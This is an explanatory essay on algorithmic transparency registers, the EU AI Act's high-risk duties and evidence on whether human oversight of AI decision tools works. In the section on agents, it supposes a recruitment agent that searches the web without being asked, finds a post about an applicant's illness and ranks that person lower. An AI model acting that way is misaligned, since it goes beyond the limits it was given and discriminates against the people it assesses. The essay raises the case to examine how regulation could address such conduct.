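Each department must identify every in-scope tool it uses and then publish the records, according to the UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The number of published records therefore cannot show how complete the register is unless departments also publish their lists of in-scope tools. The Cornell researchers had the same difficulty, since they could count audits but not the tools that should have been audited.

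The UK requirement is also less strict than the word "mandatory" suggests. The UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) requires departments to publish a record or show how they plan to. A department seeking approval for certain high-risk spending must explain how it is meeting this commitment, but answering "no" does not automatically lead to rejection. This gives officials some leverage when a department most wants money, but it does not help a member of the public who suspects that a record is missing.

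New York City's register of the tools its agencies use has a similar weakness. A 2026 state audit noted that the city relies on agencies to report the AI they use (City & State, 2026). The city's technology office replied that its March report had documented a record number of tools. That number could have risen because agencies reported more fully or because they used more AI.

Critics in the UK doubt that publishing records is enough. In *UK public sector AI use requires accountability to protect fundamental rights*, the digital rights charity Glitch supports more transparency but is deeply concerned about the lack of regulation and accountability infrastructure. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights began an inquiry into the broader problem in July 2025 and received more than 70 written submissions.

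In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people are often unaware when AI is used in ways that affect them. It linked a greater likelihood of harm to this lack of awareness and to the difficulty of learning why a system produced a result. The committee heard about systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and others that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. It called the law patchy and confused, and noted that no single body coordinates AI regulation.

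The UK Joint Committee on Human Rights says the government has concentrated on the economic benefits of AI, while taking important steps to reduce some risks, especially to national security. The committee wants a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Privacy International, which gave evidence to the inquiry and is campaigning for such a law, reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline for the government's response has passed with no commitments.

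The committee also objects that AI developers can pass liability to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot risks. New York's law, for example, makes the employer responsible for the bias audit rather than the company that made the tool. Developers could do more of the testing, but they do not know whether a recruiter reads 200 applications or 1,000, so the deployer must remain responsible for describing the human role.

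### Where to set the threshold

UK data protection law also applies extra safeguards only to significant decisions that are "solely automated". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the data protection regulator, explains how organisations can work out whether their decisions are solely automated. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, by the law reform charity JUSTICE, points out that these safeguards did not apply to the benefits department because it kept a human involved in its decisions. JUSTICE recommended that the department publish how automation feeds into the official's final decision, which is roughly what an ATRS record is for.

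Two other US states have set different thresholds for hiring tools, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The table's last column applies each threshold to a score that staff weigh equally with two other factors.

| Scheme | What triggers the duty | Would the equally weighted score be covered? |
|---|---|---|
| UK data protection safeguards | A solely automated decision with significant effects | No, if staff really decide |
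| New York City | Output used alone, given the most weight, or used to overrule other conclusions | No |
| Connecticut, from October 2027 | Output that is a substantial factor in an employment decision | Probably |
| UK transparency records | A tool that meaningfully assists a public body's decision about people | Yes |
| Illinois, since January 2026 | Use of AI for covered employment purposes | Yes |

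Illinois comes closest to requiring disclosure regardless of how much a human decides. Its law covers AI features in ordinary office software as well as specialised hiring tools, so employers could send notices about trivial uses that people soon learn to ignore. By June 2026, the state had also postponed its detailed rules, leaving employers unsure what a notice must contain. Connecticut will require disclosure of the tool's trade name, its purpose, the kinds and sources of data, and a contact, but not of what a person does with the output.

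A low threshold for disclosure, with only a short notice required, would avoid much of this trouble. The employer or department would have to disclose that it uses a tool and describe the part staff play, and could reserve longer documents for tools with more influence. Saying that a human decides would no longer exempt it from disclosure, and an applicant or regulator could challenge that claim because it would be public.

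A regulator could test the claim with fairly simple records. For the CV-scoring tool, it could ask how many low-scoring applications a recruiter opened, how long the recruiter spent on them, and how many reached an interview. It is harder to tell whether the recruiter noticed the tool's mistakes, but if nobody opened the low-scoring applications, the employer cannot truthfully say that a recruiter made every decision.

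## The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems

In New York, an employer can avoid disclosing a hiring tool by giving its score slightly less weight than a recruiter's rating. The EU's AI Act makes this harder because it generally treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, even if a recruiter makes the final decision. It gives both the provider and the employer duties that cover intended use, documentation and human oversight. These duties will not apply until December 2027, so there is no record yet of how well companies comply.

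The European Parliament and Council's *EU AI Act* (2024) sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and leaves most systems almost unregulated. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or the safety component of a product, for which EU safety law already requires an outside assessment, as with many medical devices. It can also be high-risk because it has one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, policing and essential services such as benefits and credit.

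### What counts as the intended purpose

The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use". The evidence of that purpose is the provider's instructions, technical documentation, sales material and public statements, so a hiring-software company's brochure counts as well as its manual.

The intended purpose helps determine whether a system is high-risk and sets the conditions under which the provider must show that the system works. The provider must also consider foreseeable misuse.

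The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider sells the system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026.

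Some lawyers favour a narrower reading for general-purpose systems. An article in CEE Legal Matters sets out the argument that intending a use is different from failing to prevent it, so most of the responsibility should fall on the deployer. It adds that regulators might disagree if a provider's usage policy mentions a high-risk application. For example, OpenAI's rule on human review suggests that customers may use its models for hiring decisions if a person reviews those decisions. Under the Commission's draft, that rule might not exclude hiring from the product's intended purpose.

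The Act exempts a listed use from high-risk status if the system does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as converting CVs to a common format, and poses no significant risk. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and a tool that ranks applicants on their skills and work history almost certainly does so. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* notes that a tool may be high-risk even when a recruiter is formally responsible for the decision, if its output heavily influences which candidates advance. The Commission's draft guidelines also cover the hiring of freelancers and platform workers, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*.

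It is less clear whether the Act covers the welfare tool described earlier. Deciding who gets benefits is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, not software that just follows rules people wrote. If officials chose the points themselves, the tool might fall outside the Act, even though it stops payments. The Act would probably apply if the provider had derived the points from old cases.

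### The duties of provider and deployer

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must write technical documentation that lets an authority judge whether the system complies (Article 11). Annex IV lists what it must contain, including:

- the intended purpose, and the main design choices with the reasons for them
- the origin of the training data
- signed and dated test reports, and the system's accuracy for particular groups of people
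- an assessment of the human oversight the system needs
- a plan for monitoring the system after sale.

This is much more than most model cards contain. Smaller companies may use a simplified form under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July.

Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions for use that are complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to them. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy the provider found in tests, known risks, how to interpret the output and what oversight the system needs. The Act does not require providers to make the instructions comprehensible to anyone else, such as a job applicant.

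The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively (Article 14). The provider builds some oversight measures into the software, such as a way to override an output, and identifies others for the deployer to carry out.

The deployer must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26). It must also monitor the system, tell the provider about risks and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Under a separate duty, providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The 2026 amendment requires them only to take measures to support that literacy, but it keeps the stricter requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems.

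### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks applicants for shop jobs, and a retail chain buys it. The company might state the intended purpose like this:

> The tool ranks applications for shop jobs in Ireland by comparing CVs and application forms with criteria that a recruiter sets. Trained recruiters use the ranking to decide which applications to read first, and read every application before rejecting it. The tool is not for automatic rejection, decisions about existing staff, or CVs in languages other than English.

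An assessor can check this statement because it specifies the users, the people affected, the recruiter's role and the limits. A statement such as "Helps companies hire better" would give the assessor almost nothing to check. The assessor then reads the sales material. If the provider promises in a brochure that the system will "clear 80 per cent of applications before anyone opens a CV", the brochure contradicts the instructions, and both are evidence of the intended purpose.

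The assessor would then ask for the main documents.

| Document | Who produces it | What it contains | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Software company | Design choices, training data, test reports, oversight measures | Authorities, on request |
| Instructions for use | Software company | Intended purpose, accuracy, the meaning of a score, what recruiters must do | The retailer, and the public through an EU database |
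| Declaration of conformity | Software company | A signed statement that the tool meets the Act's requirements | The public, through the same database |
| Logs | The tool, automatically | Events during use, such as each ranking | The company or retailer that holds them, and authorities on request |
| Notice to applicants | Retailer | The fact that it uses the tool in decisions about them | Applicants |

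Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the overseer must have, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The second column below gives one way the software company could support each.

| The overseer must be able to | In the ranking tool | What an assessor would ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool's abilities and limits, and detect faults | The instructions give error rates for unusual careers, and the screen warns of sudden shifts in scores | The tests behind the error rates, and whether recruiters can say which CVs the tool handles badly |
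| Stay aware of automation bias | The tool hides its score until the recruiter has rated the application | Training records, and how often recruiters' ratings differ from the tool's |
| Interpret the output correctly | The screen explains that a score measures fit with the recruiter's criteria, not likely job performance | Recruiters' own explanations of what a score of 72 means |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | A recruiter can move any applicant up or down without a manager's approval | A log of these changes and of what happened to the applicants |
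| Intervene or stop the tool | A pause button puts applications back in order of arrival | A demonstration, and the names of the people allowed to use the button |

The assessor must also find out who the overseer is. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish between a "gate", a person without whom the process produces no decision, and a "switch", a person who can change a process that otherwise runs without them. A recruiter who must approve every shortlist is a gate, while a manager who watches the rankings and can halt the tool is a switch. Baum and Laux argue that the Act's idea of oversight is the switch, and that an overseer needs the preparation and capacity to intervene as well as the position to do so. One person may have both roles, as when the recruiter who approves the shortlists is also responsible for noticing that the approvals have become automatic.

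Suppose the retailer receives 1,000 applications and its records show that recruiters opened 240. The retailer rejected the other 760 applicants without anyone reading their applications. The instructions are clear, but the retailer does not use the tool as they describe, so it has broken its duty to follow them. The software company may also be at fault if its brochure encouraged this practice, or if it learned of it and did nothing.

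This check is possible only if the records show which applications a recruiter opened. The Act requires automatic logs that help to identify risks, but does not specify that hiring tools must log opened applications. An employer should therefore ask for this before buying a tool.

### Who assesses the system

For most uses on the Act's list, including hiring, the provider, not an outside body, carries out the conformity assessment before sale. The provider checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act, and checks that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs the declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark.

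Independent organisations called notified bodies assess some biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance. The provider can assess such a system itself only if it has fully applied approved standards, most of which do not exist yet. Providers of AI in medical devices and other regulated products follow the assessment procedure that already applies to the product.

Public authorities check systems after they reach the market. Each EU country appoints market surveillance authorities, which can demand documents, order changes and have a system withdrawn. The amendment makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, solely responsible for supervising many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. For example, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI if it sold a hiring tool based on one of its own models, but a national authority would supervise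 a start-up that built a similar tool on the same model.

Self-assessment avoids a queue for scarce outside experts, and the provider knows its system best. But it lets a company decide whether its own documents are good enough, and authorities can correct mistakes only in the systems they examine. New York's experience suggests that waiting for complaints is not enough, so EU countries will need to look for problems themselves, though many were late setting up their authorities.

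### What the public can see

Providers must register high-risk systems in an EU database. For the ranking tool, anyone will be able to read the tool's intended purpose, a short description of the data it uses and how it works, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. The US hospital rule, by contrast, gave the public no access to model cards. The EU database also has a non-public section for police and migration systems.

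The database will not contain test reports or logs, and it will not show that the retailer uses the tool, because only public bodies have to register as deployers. Applicants will learn about the tool from the retailer, which must inform people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. This duty applies regardless of how much weight the score has. Applicants can also ask for an explanation of the tool's role if a decision significantly harms them.

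Authorities can see the full technical documentation and the training and test data, and can obtain the source code if other checks are not enough. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can also get documents. Under the amendment, they request these documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the company if necessary. These bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask the company directly.

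The amendment reduced what the public can learn about tools that providers consider exempt. A provider must still register such a tool and state which exemption it relies on, but no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons. For example, a job applicant may learn that a provider considers its CV tool preparatory, but not why. The provider must keep its full assessment, which authorities can request.

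### Late standards and a later deadline

The Act sets general requirements and leaves much of the technical detail to European standards. If a provider follows an approved standard, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. The organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a note updated in October 2026. By then, only the standard on quality management had been published.

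An earlier version of the draft standard prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, according to ISS's catalogue entry *prSRPS EN 18229:2025*. The draft now covers only logging and went out for comment on 28 May 2026, according to iTeh's *prEN 18229-1*. Transparency has moved to a second part, which StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists as prEN 18229-2.

Human oversight is now the subject of prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published that draft on 7 August and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). A copy costs at least €105.20, which may deter a small charity or a job applicant from reading it. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in how the standards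 organisations work.

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules, citing delays with the standards and the national authorities. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, six days before the rules for listed uses were due to apply. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

The rules will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A system counts as on the market from its first sale, so a company that sells one copy of its ranking tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version without meeting the requirements. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. Software usually changes often, so many companies may not stay exempt for long, but the rule gives them a reason to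 delay a redesign or describe it as minor.

### Testing whether oversight is effective

Article 14 requires effective human oversight but sets no threshold for how effective it must be. For example, if an authority inserted 20 plainly wrong rankings into the tool and the retailer's recruiters corrected 12, the Act does not establish whether that 60 per cent would be enough.

In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) argues that neither a regulator nor a customer can verify an overseer's ability to overturn a bad output. They can see that an employer appointed and trained someone, but Bauer considers such procedures a poor substitute for evidence of that ability. Bauer, whose firm sells compliance advice, concludes that a provider can vouch for it only by accepting liability if the work fails.

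Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) call for measurable criteria in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*. They focus mainly on fairness, for which they say the Act gives no specific metrics, but they also doubt the assumption that people can effectively oversee algorithms. They recommend combining the law with industry standards and published metrics.

A single pass mark for human oversight across all systems would work badly. A mistake in an asylum case can do far more harm than one in ranking applicants for a shop job, and reviewers required to change 5 per cent of outputs could meet that target without reading them. The Act therefore ties oversight measures to a system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider can still set a pass mark for its own system before testing and record it in the technical documentation. An authority could then challenge the pass mark as well as the result. Bauer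 is right that a training certificate proves little, but testing overseers with deliberate errors can provide some direct evidence of whether they notice and correct mistakes.

### Whether providers can describe deployers' practices

The provider must specify how deployers should oversee the system, although it may never meet the people who will oversee it. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can't know whether a retailer has two recruiters or 20, or whether their manager discourages them from changing the ranking. It may write vague instructions, such as "ensure appropriate review", or strict ones that it expects busy customers to ignore. Strict instructions would also help it blame the customer when something goes wrong.

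The provider can learn more after the sale. Baum and Laux point out that the deployer plans, uses and reviews a system while the provider is still responsible for maintaining it. The Act requires the provider to collect information on how the system performs in use, and the deployer to report risks. The Commission must publish a template for the provider's monitoring plan by September 2027. If the software company's plan tracks the share of applications that recruiters open, the company could notice that 760 of the retailer's applications went unread and change the tool to prevent this.

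The provider can therefore describe the oversight it designed and tested, but only the deployer can describe what its own staff do. The Act doesn't require most private employers to publish one. Public bodies and some other deployers, though not the retailer, must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and their assessment has to cover how they will carry out oversight.

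An employer may also take on a provider's duties if it sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, because this can turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. Under the amendment, the chatbot's original provider must then supply documentation, information on known weaknesses and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. Without that help, the employer would have to document a system it can't fully inspect.

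### Agents that choose their own steps

A fixed intended purpose suits a tool that performs the same task every time, but it suits an agent less well. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes recruitment agents that can screen and rank CVs, conduct first interviews by chat, schedule further interviews and draft rejection emails, and classifies them as high-risk. Two of these agents may have the same stated purpose but take different steps, and one agent may change its approach from one applicant to the next.

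Suppose the retailer asks an agent to find the ten best applicants. The agent searches the web for their names, finds a post about one applicant's illness and ranks that person lower. The agent is still ranking applicants, as the provider intended, but the provider's tests covered only CVs and application forms. A large enough change in the agent's behaviour after sale may count as a substantial modification, which requires a new conformity assessment. Providers can avoid a new assessment for changes they planned and documented in advance, but they cannot list every step an agent might choose.

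Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They advise providers to start by listing all the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects. They also found that the AI Office had published no specific guidance on agents by early 2026. The July amendment mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the kinds of system that notified bodies can assess.

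Human oversight also has to change, because an agent may act too fast for a person to check each step. Baum and Laux suggest that people may still be able to control such systems by setting limits in advance and revising them after seeing how the systems behave. In the hiring example, the provider could state in the intended purpose that the agent may read application documents and propose interview times, but may not search the web or send rejections. An assessor could then compare this statement with the agent's permissions and logs.

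This makes the intended purpose easier to check, but it does not show that the agent ranks people well. An agent can stay within its limits and still treat applicants unfairly, for example by asking them different questions in chat interviews. The provider would need to test the agent on many complete hiring rounds, and the retailer would need to keep checking its decisions afterwards.

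## How human oversight is tested

A hospital can appoint an overseer, write down the overseer's duties and install a stop button, and still have nobody who notices when its AI system is wrong. In a framework published in March 2026, Gaube and colleagues therefore define human oversight partly by its results, and consider it effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

Overseers can reduce harm in three ways, each harder than the last. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person notices a wrong output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person overrides wrong outputs and trusts right ones so reliably that person and system together do better than either would alone. An assessor needs to know which of these an organisation is promising, because someone who can take over from a crashed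 program may still be poor at spotting a plausible mistake.

### Describing oversight: a brain-scan example

Gaube and colleagues separate the work that the AI system helps with (the task layer) from the work of supervising it (the oversight layer). Supervision often has to happen at three levels. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs while someone can still prevent harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system or how people use it. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts.

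The framework includes a template for documenting this. One of the examples is a tool that looks for bleeding and signs of stroke in head CT scans. In the task layer, the goal is a fast and accurate diagnosis, and the risks include missed bleeding, delay and unnecessary treatment. The tool highlights suspicious areas, estimates the probability of bleeding and moves urgent scans up the queue. Radiologists decide what goes into the report, often under time pressure and with interruptions. The table gives a shortened version of the oversight layer.

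| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Catch a wrong output for one patient | Find recurring errors, such as worse results for one group of patients | Enforce device rules, professional standards and contracts |
| People | The radiologist writing the report | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies |
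| What they monitor | The scan, the tool's output, the patient's history | Alert rates, overrides, incident reports | Audit findings, reports of harm |
| When | Continuously | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents or updates | At set audits and after serious incidents |
| What they can do | Override the tool, get a second opinion | Retrain, restrict or suspend the tool | Order retraining, restrict use, withdraw certification |
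| What can go wrong | Automation bias, too many alerts | Slow recognition, unclear responsibility | Incomplete data, outdated rules |

Filling in the template can expose a weak design before anyone is hurt. In a hiring example, it showed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. In the brain-scan example, the radiologist who uses the tool also oversees it in real time, and so has to notice when they are relying on it too much. Baum and Laux argue that organisations should treat such double roles as a design problem.

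Gaube and colleagues completed the four published examples themselves and did not measure whether hospitals that use the template catch more errors. A completed template gives an assessor a description of the oversight and helps them judge whether it is adequate. The assessor still has to find out whether the radiologists work as described and whether they catch the tool's mistakes.

### From checklists to experiments

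Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect tests of oversight to range from simple checklists to experiments. A checklist might ask whether the overseer has had adequate training, knows that people tend to trust AI too much, and has a stop button. In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed its errors and corrected them accurately.

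Checklists are easy to use, but an organisation can pass one even if its reviewers catch no errors. Experiments can measure whether reviewers catch errors, but they require expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction. Their results may not apply to other workplaces, or to the same workplace after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest adding an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. This approach would miss an organisation with perfect paperwork and inattentive reviewers, so it seems better to base the decision on how severe an error could be.

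*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) similarly pairs legal requirements with ways to verify them. For human oversight, these include checking that the organisation has defined and documented its arrangements, and assessing whether operators can supervise the system and intervene. An assessor can draw on six main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
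|---|---|---|
| Staffing and training records | Whether trained people have the job, and how many cases each handles | Whether they notice errors |
| Authority to stop the system | Whether an overseer can halt it without asking permission | Whether they would do so under pressure |
| Time per case | Whether a proper review was possible | What the reviewer did with the time |
| Override rate | How often reviewers disagree with the system | Whether they were right to disagree |
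| Seeded errors | The share of planted mistakes that reviewers catch | Whether they catch other kinds of mistake |
| Outcome reviews | Whether final decisions turned out to be right | The result of the option nobody chose |

Arithmetic can rule out some claims about oversight. A reviewer who clears 400 cases in a seven-hour day has 63 seconds for each, which may be enough to check an address but not to read a medical file. Long review times are weaker evidence of careful review, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else.

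Outcome reviews provide the most direct evidence of harm, but they are slow and often incomplete. A retailer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. A hospital can learn more, because later scans and the patient's recovery can reveal bleeding that both the tool and the radiologist missed.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. Two reviewers check the same decisions separately, and each overrides 50.

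| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions overridden | 50 | 50 |
| Errors corrected | 45 | 5 |
| Right answers spoiled | 5 | 45 |
| Errors missed | 55 | 95 |
| **Errors left after review** | **60** | **140** |

Both reviewers override 5 per cent of the 1,000 decisions. The first reduces the number of errors from 100 to 60, while the second raises it to 140, so the organisation would do better without the second reviewer. The second reviewer does no better than chance. Since one decision in ten is wrong, reversing 50 decisions at random would, on average, correct five errors and introduce 45 new ones.

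A minimum override rate would therefore be a poor rule. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, describes guidance that comes close to such a rule. He reports that European and British data protection bodies have warned that a decision may count as solely automated if the human reviewer agrees with the system too often. The guidance addresses the real problem of reviewers who approve everything, but both reviewers in the example would satisfy it.

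A very low rate is also hard to interpret, because both careful and inattentive reviewers can produce one. Testers can tell the two apart by seeding errors and observing how reviewers respond.

The assessor has to mix the planted errors with correct cases, since otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The planted errors should look like the mistakes the system makes in practice, and someone must remove them before they affect a patient or applicant. Small tests are imprecise. If a reviewer catches 9 of 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 26 to 66 per cent. If the reviewer catches 90 of 200, the range narrows to about 38 to 52 per cent.

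Some errors are also more serious than others. If the five right answers that the first reviewer made wrong were all correct warnings of bleeding in the brain, and the 45 errors the reviewer corrected were all false alarms, the hospital might prefer to use the tool without the reviewer. An assessor should therefore report missed dangers and false alarms separately.

When a reviewer does not act on a planted error, the framework by Gaube and colleagues helps identify the cause. The information may have been unavailable, or the reviewer may have overlooked or misread it. A reviewer who recognised the error may have lacked the authority or time to act. More training would help a reviewer who misreads a warning, but not one whose screen never shows it.

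### Professionals given fair and discriminatory advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest experiments on human oversight. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI system.

The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs or loans. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could return or keep borrowed money. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI model. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out both.

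In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking then chose between applicants in 12 pairs. 460 worked alone, 474 received advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. Their pay depended partly on how well a chosen applicant had done in the sums or how much money the applicant had returned. The researchers told those using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

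The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the discriminatory advice. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time. The advice still affected whom they chose, although an assessor who saw them reject so many recommendations might conclude that they were judging independently. Professionals working without advice tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic model, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians.

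The professionals' own preferences also influenced their choices, about equally with and without AI. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, because most would have earned more by following the advice. The warning about discrimination was clear and accurate, but people who received it followed the advice as readily as those advised by a fair model.

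The experiment was a more direct test of how people use advice than of assigned oversight. The professionals' job did not include finding discrimination, and they had a financial reason to accept a biased prediction if it was accurate. They knew only six facts about each applicant. In later interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on whether past decisions had been right. A hospital or retailer has little reason to expect better results if it gives its reviewers neither clear guidance nor feedback.

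### What other experiments add

Earlier experiments also gave little reason to assume that people and AI improve each other's decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

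Those experiments involved much older AI systems than people use now, and the average covers very different tasks. The finding also concerns synergy, which is more than most oversight needs. If staff working without AI would make 50 errors in the 1,000 decisions described earlier, the first reviewer, who leaves 60, would fail the test of synergy but would still remove 40 of the system's 100 errors.

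The choice of comparison can also make poor oversight look effective. Suppose staff alone would make 200 errors, the tool alone 100, and the tool and second reviewer together 140. A vendor could truthfully report that the tool and reviewer together make fewer errors than staff alone, even though the tool makes fewer still without the reviewer. An assessor should ask for all three figures.

Practice with a system does not necessarily help people oversee it. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. In experiments cited by Green, explanations led people to trust recommendations more, including wrong ones.

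Better systems may also be harder to oversee. Gaube and colleagues cite Rieger and colleagues (2025) on why highly reliable decision support often leads to suboptimal performance. They also cite an observational study at several medical centres by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which examined the risk that doctors performing colonoscopies lose skill after working with AI. A reviewer who passes a test this year may therefore do worse in two years, so organisations need to repeat the tests.

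### Call screeners who resisted wrong scores

The best field evidence in favour of human oversight comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has helped them by giving each case a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a high enough risk of a child being removed from home, the case became a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

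The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs, partly because database searches wrongly returned zeros. Most displayed scores were still correct or nearly so, but some were far too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. It covered 11,802 referrals, after excluding cases in which workers had no choice.

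The workers often compensated for scores that were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they sent almost 60 per cent of cases for investigation if the correct score was higher, and around 30 per cent otherwise. Later events supported these decisions. More than half of the underestimated cases that workers sent for investigation led the county to provide services to the family, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Cases that should have been mandatory were about equally likely to be investigated regardless of the displayed score.

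Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They chose to investigate 66 per cent of all the cases marked mandatory, and 57 per cent of those marked mandatory by mistake. The difference suggests they recognised some of the false alarms. But most families whom the tool wrongly placed in this group still faced an investigation, although some of the calls may have justified one anyway.

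The workers had advantages that many overseers lack. They could hear the caller's account and look up the original records, which often contained the information the tool had miscounted. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues do not know whether workers who started later would do as well, and their study could not isolate the effect of any one condition.

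Some errors are also easier to catch than others. A worker who opens the records can see that a family has a history with the agency that the score does not seem to reflect. A mistaken prediction based on correct information is much harder to recognise, because nobody yet knows what will happen to the child. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people can catch faulty inputs than that they can improve on a working model's forecasts.

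The workers also seem to have corrected individual cases without discovering the fault behind them. Systemic oversight, in which someone compares decisions with scores across hundreds of cases, might have found it sooner. Good real-time reviewers can make such oversight look less urgent because they correct errors without drawing attention to them.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms as the policies expect.

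Policies that restrict solely automated decisions are the easiest to avoid, because an agency can add a person who approves everything. Human discretion can also create new problems. Judges in several US jurisdictions often rejected a tool's recommendation to release defendants, and many treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Policies that require meaningful human involvement do not define it, and commonly rely on explanations, training or the power to override the tool. Green reports that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

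Green also argues that a promise of human oversight makes people feel safe about a system that an agency should have improved or rejected, and that it shifts blame onto the people who use the system. This argument would apply even if reviewers did somewhat better. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the companies that supplied the technology blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators made a serious mistake, but they had not chosen the system.

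Courts can do something similar. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because a score has no purpose unless it can change decisions, and if it can, it needs to be good enough to rely on.

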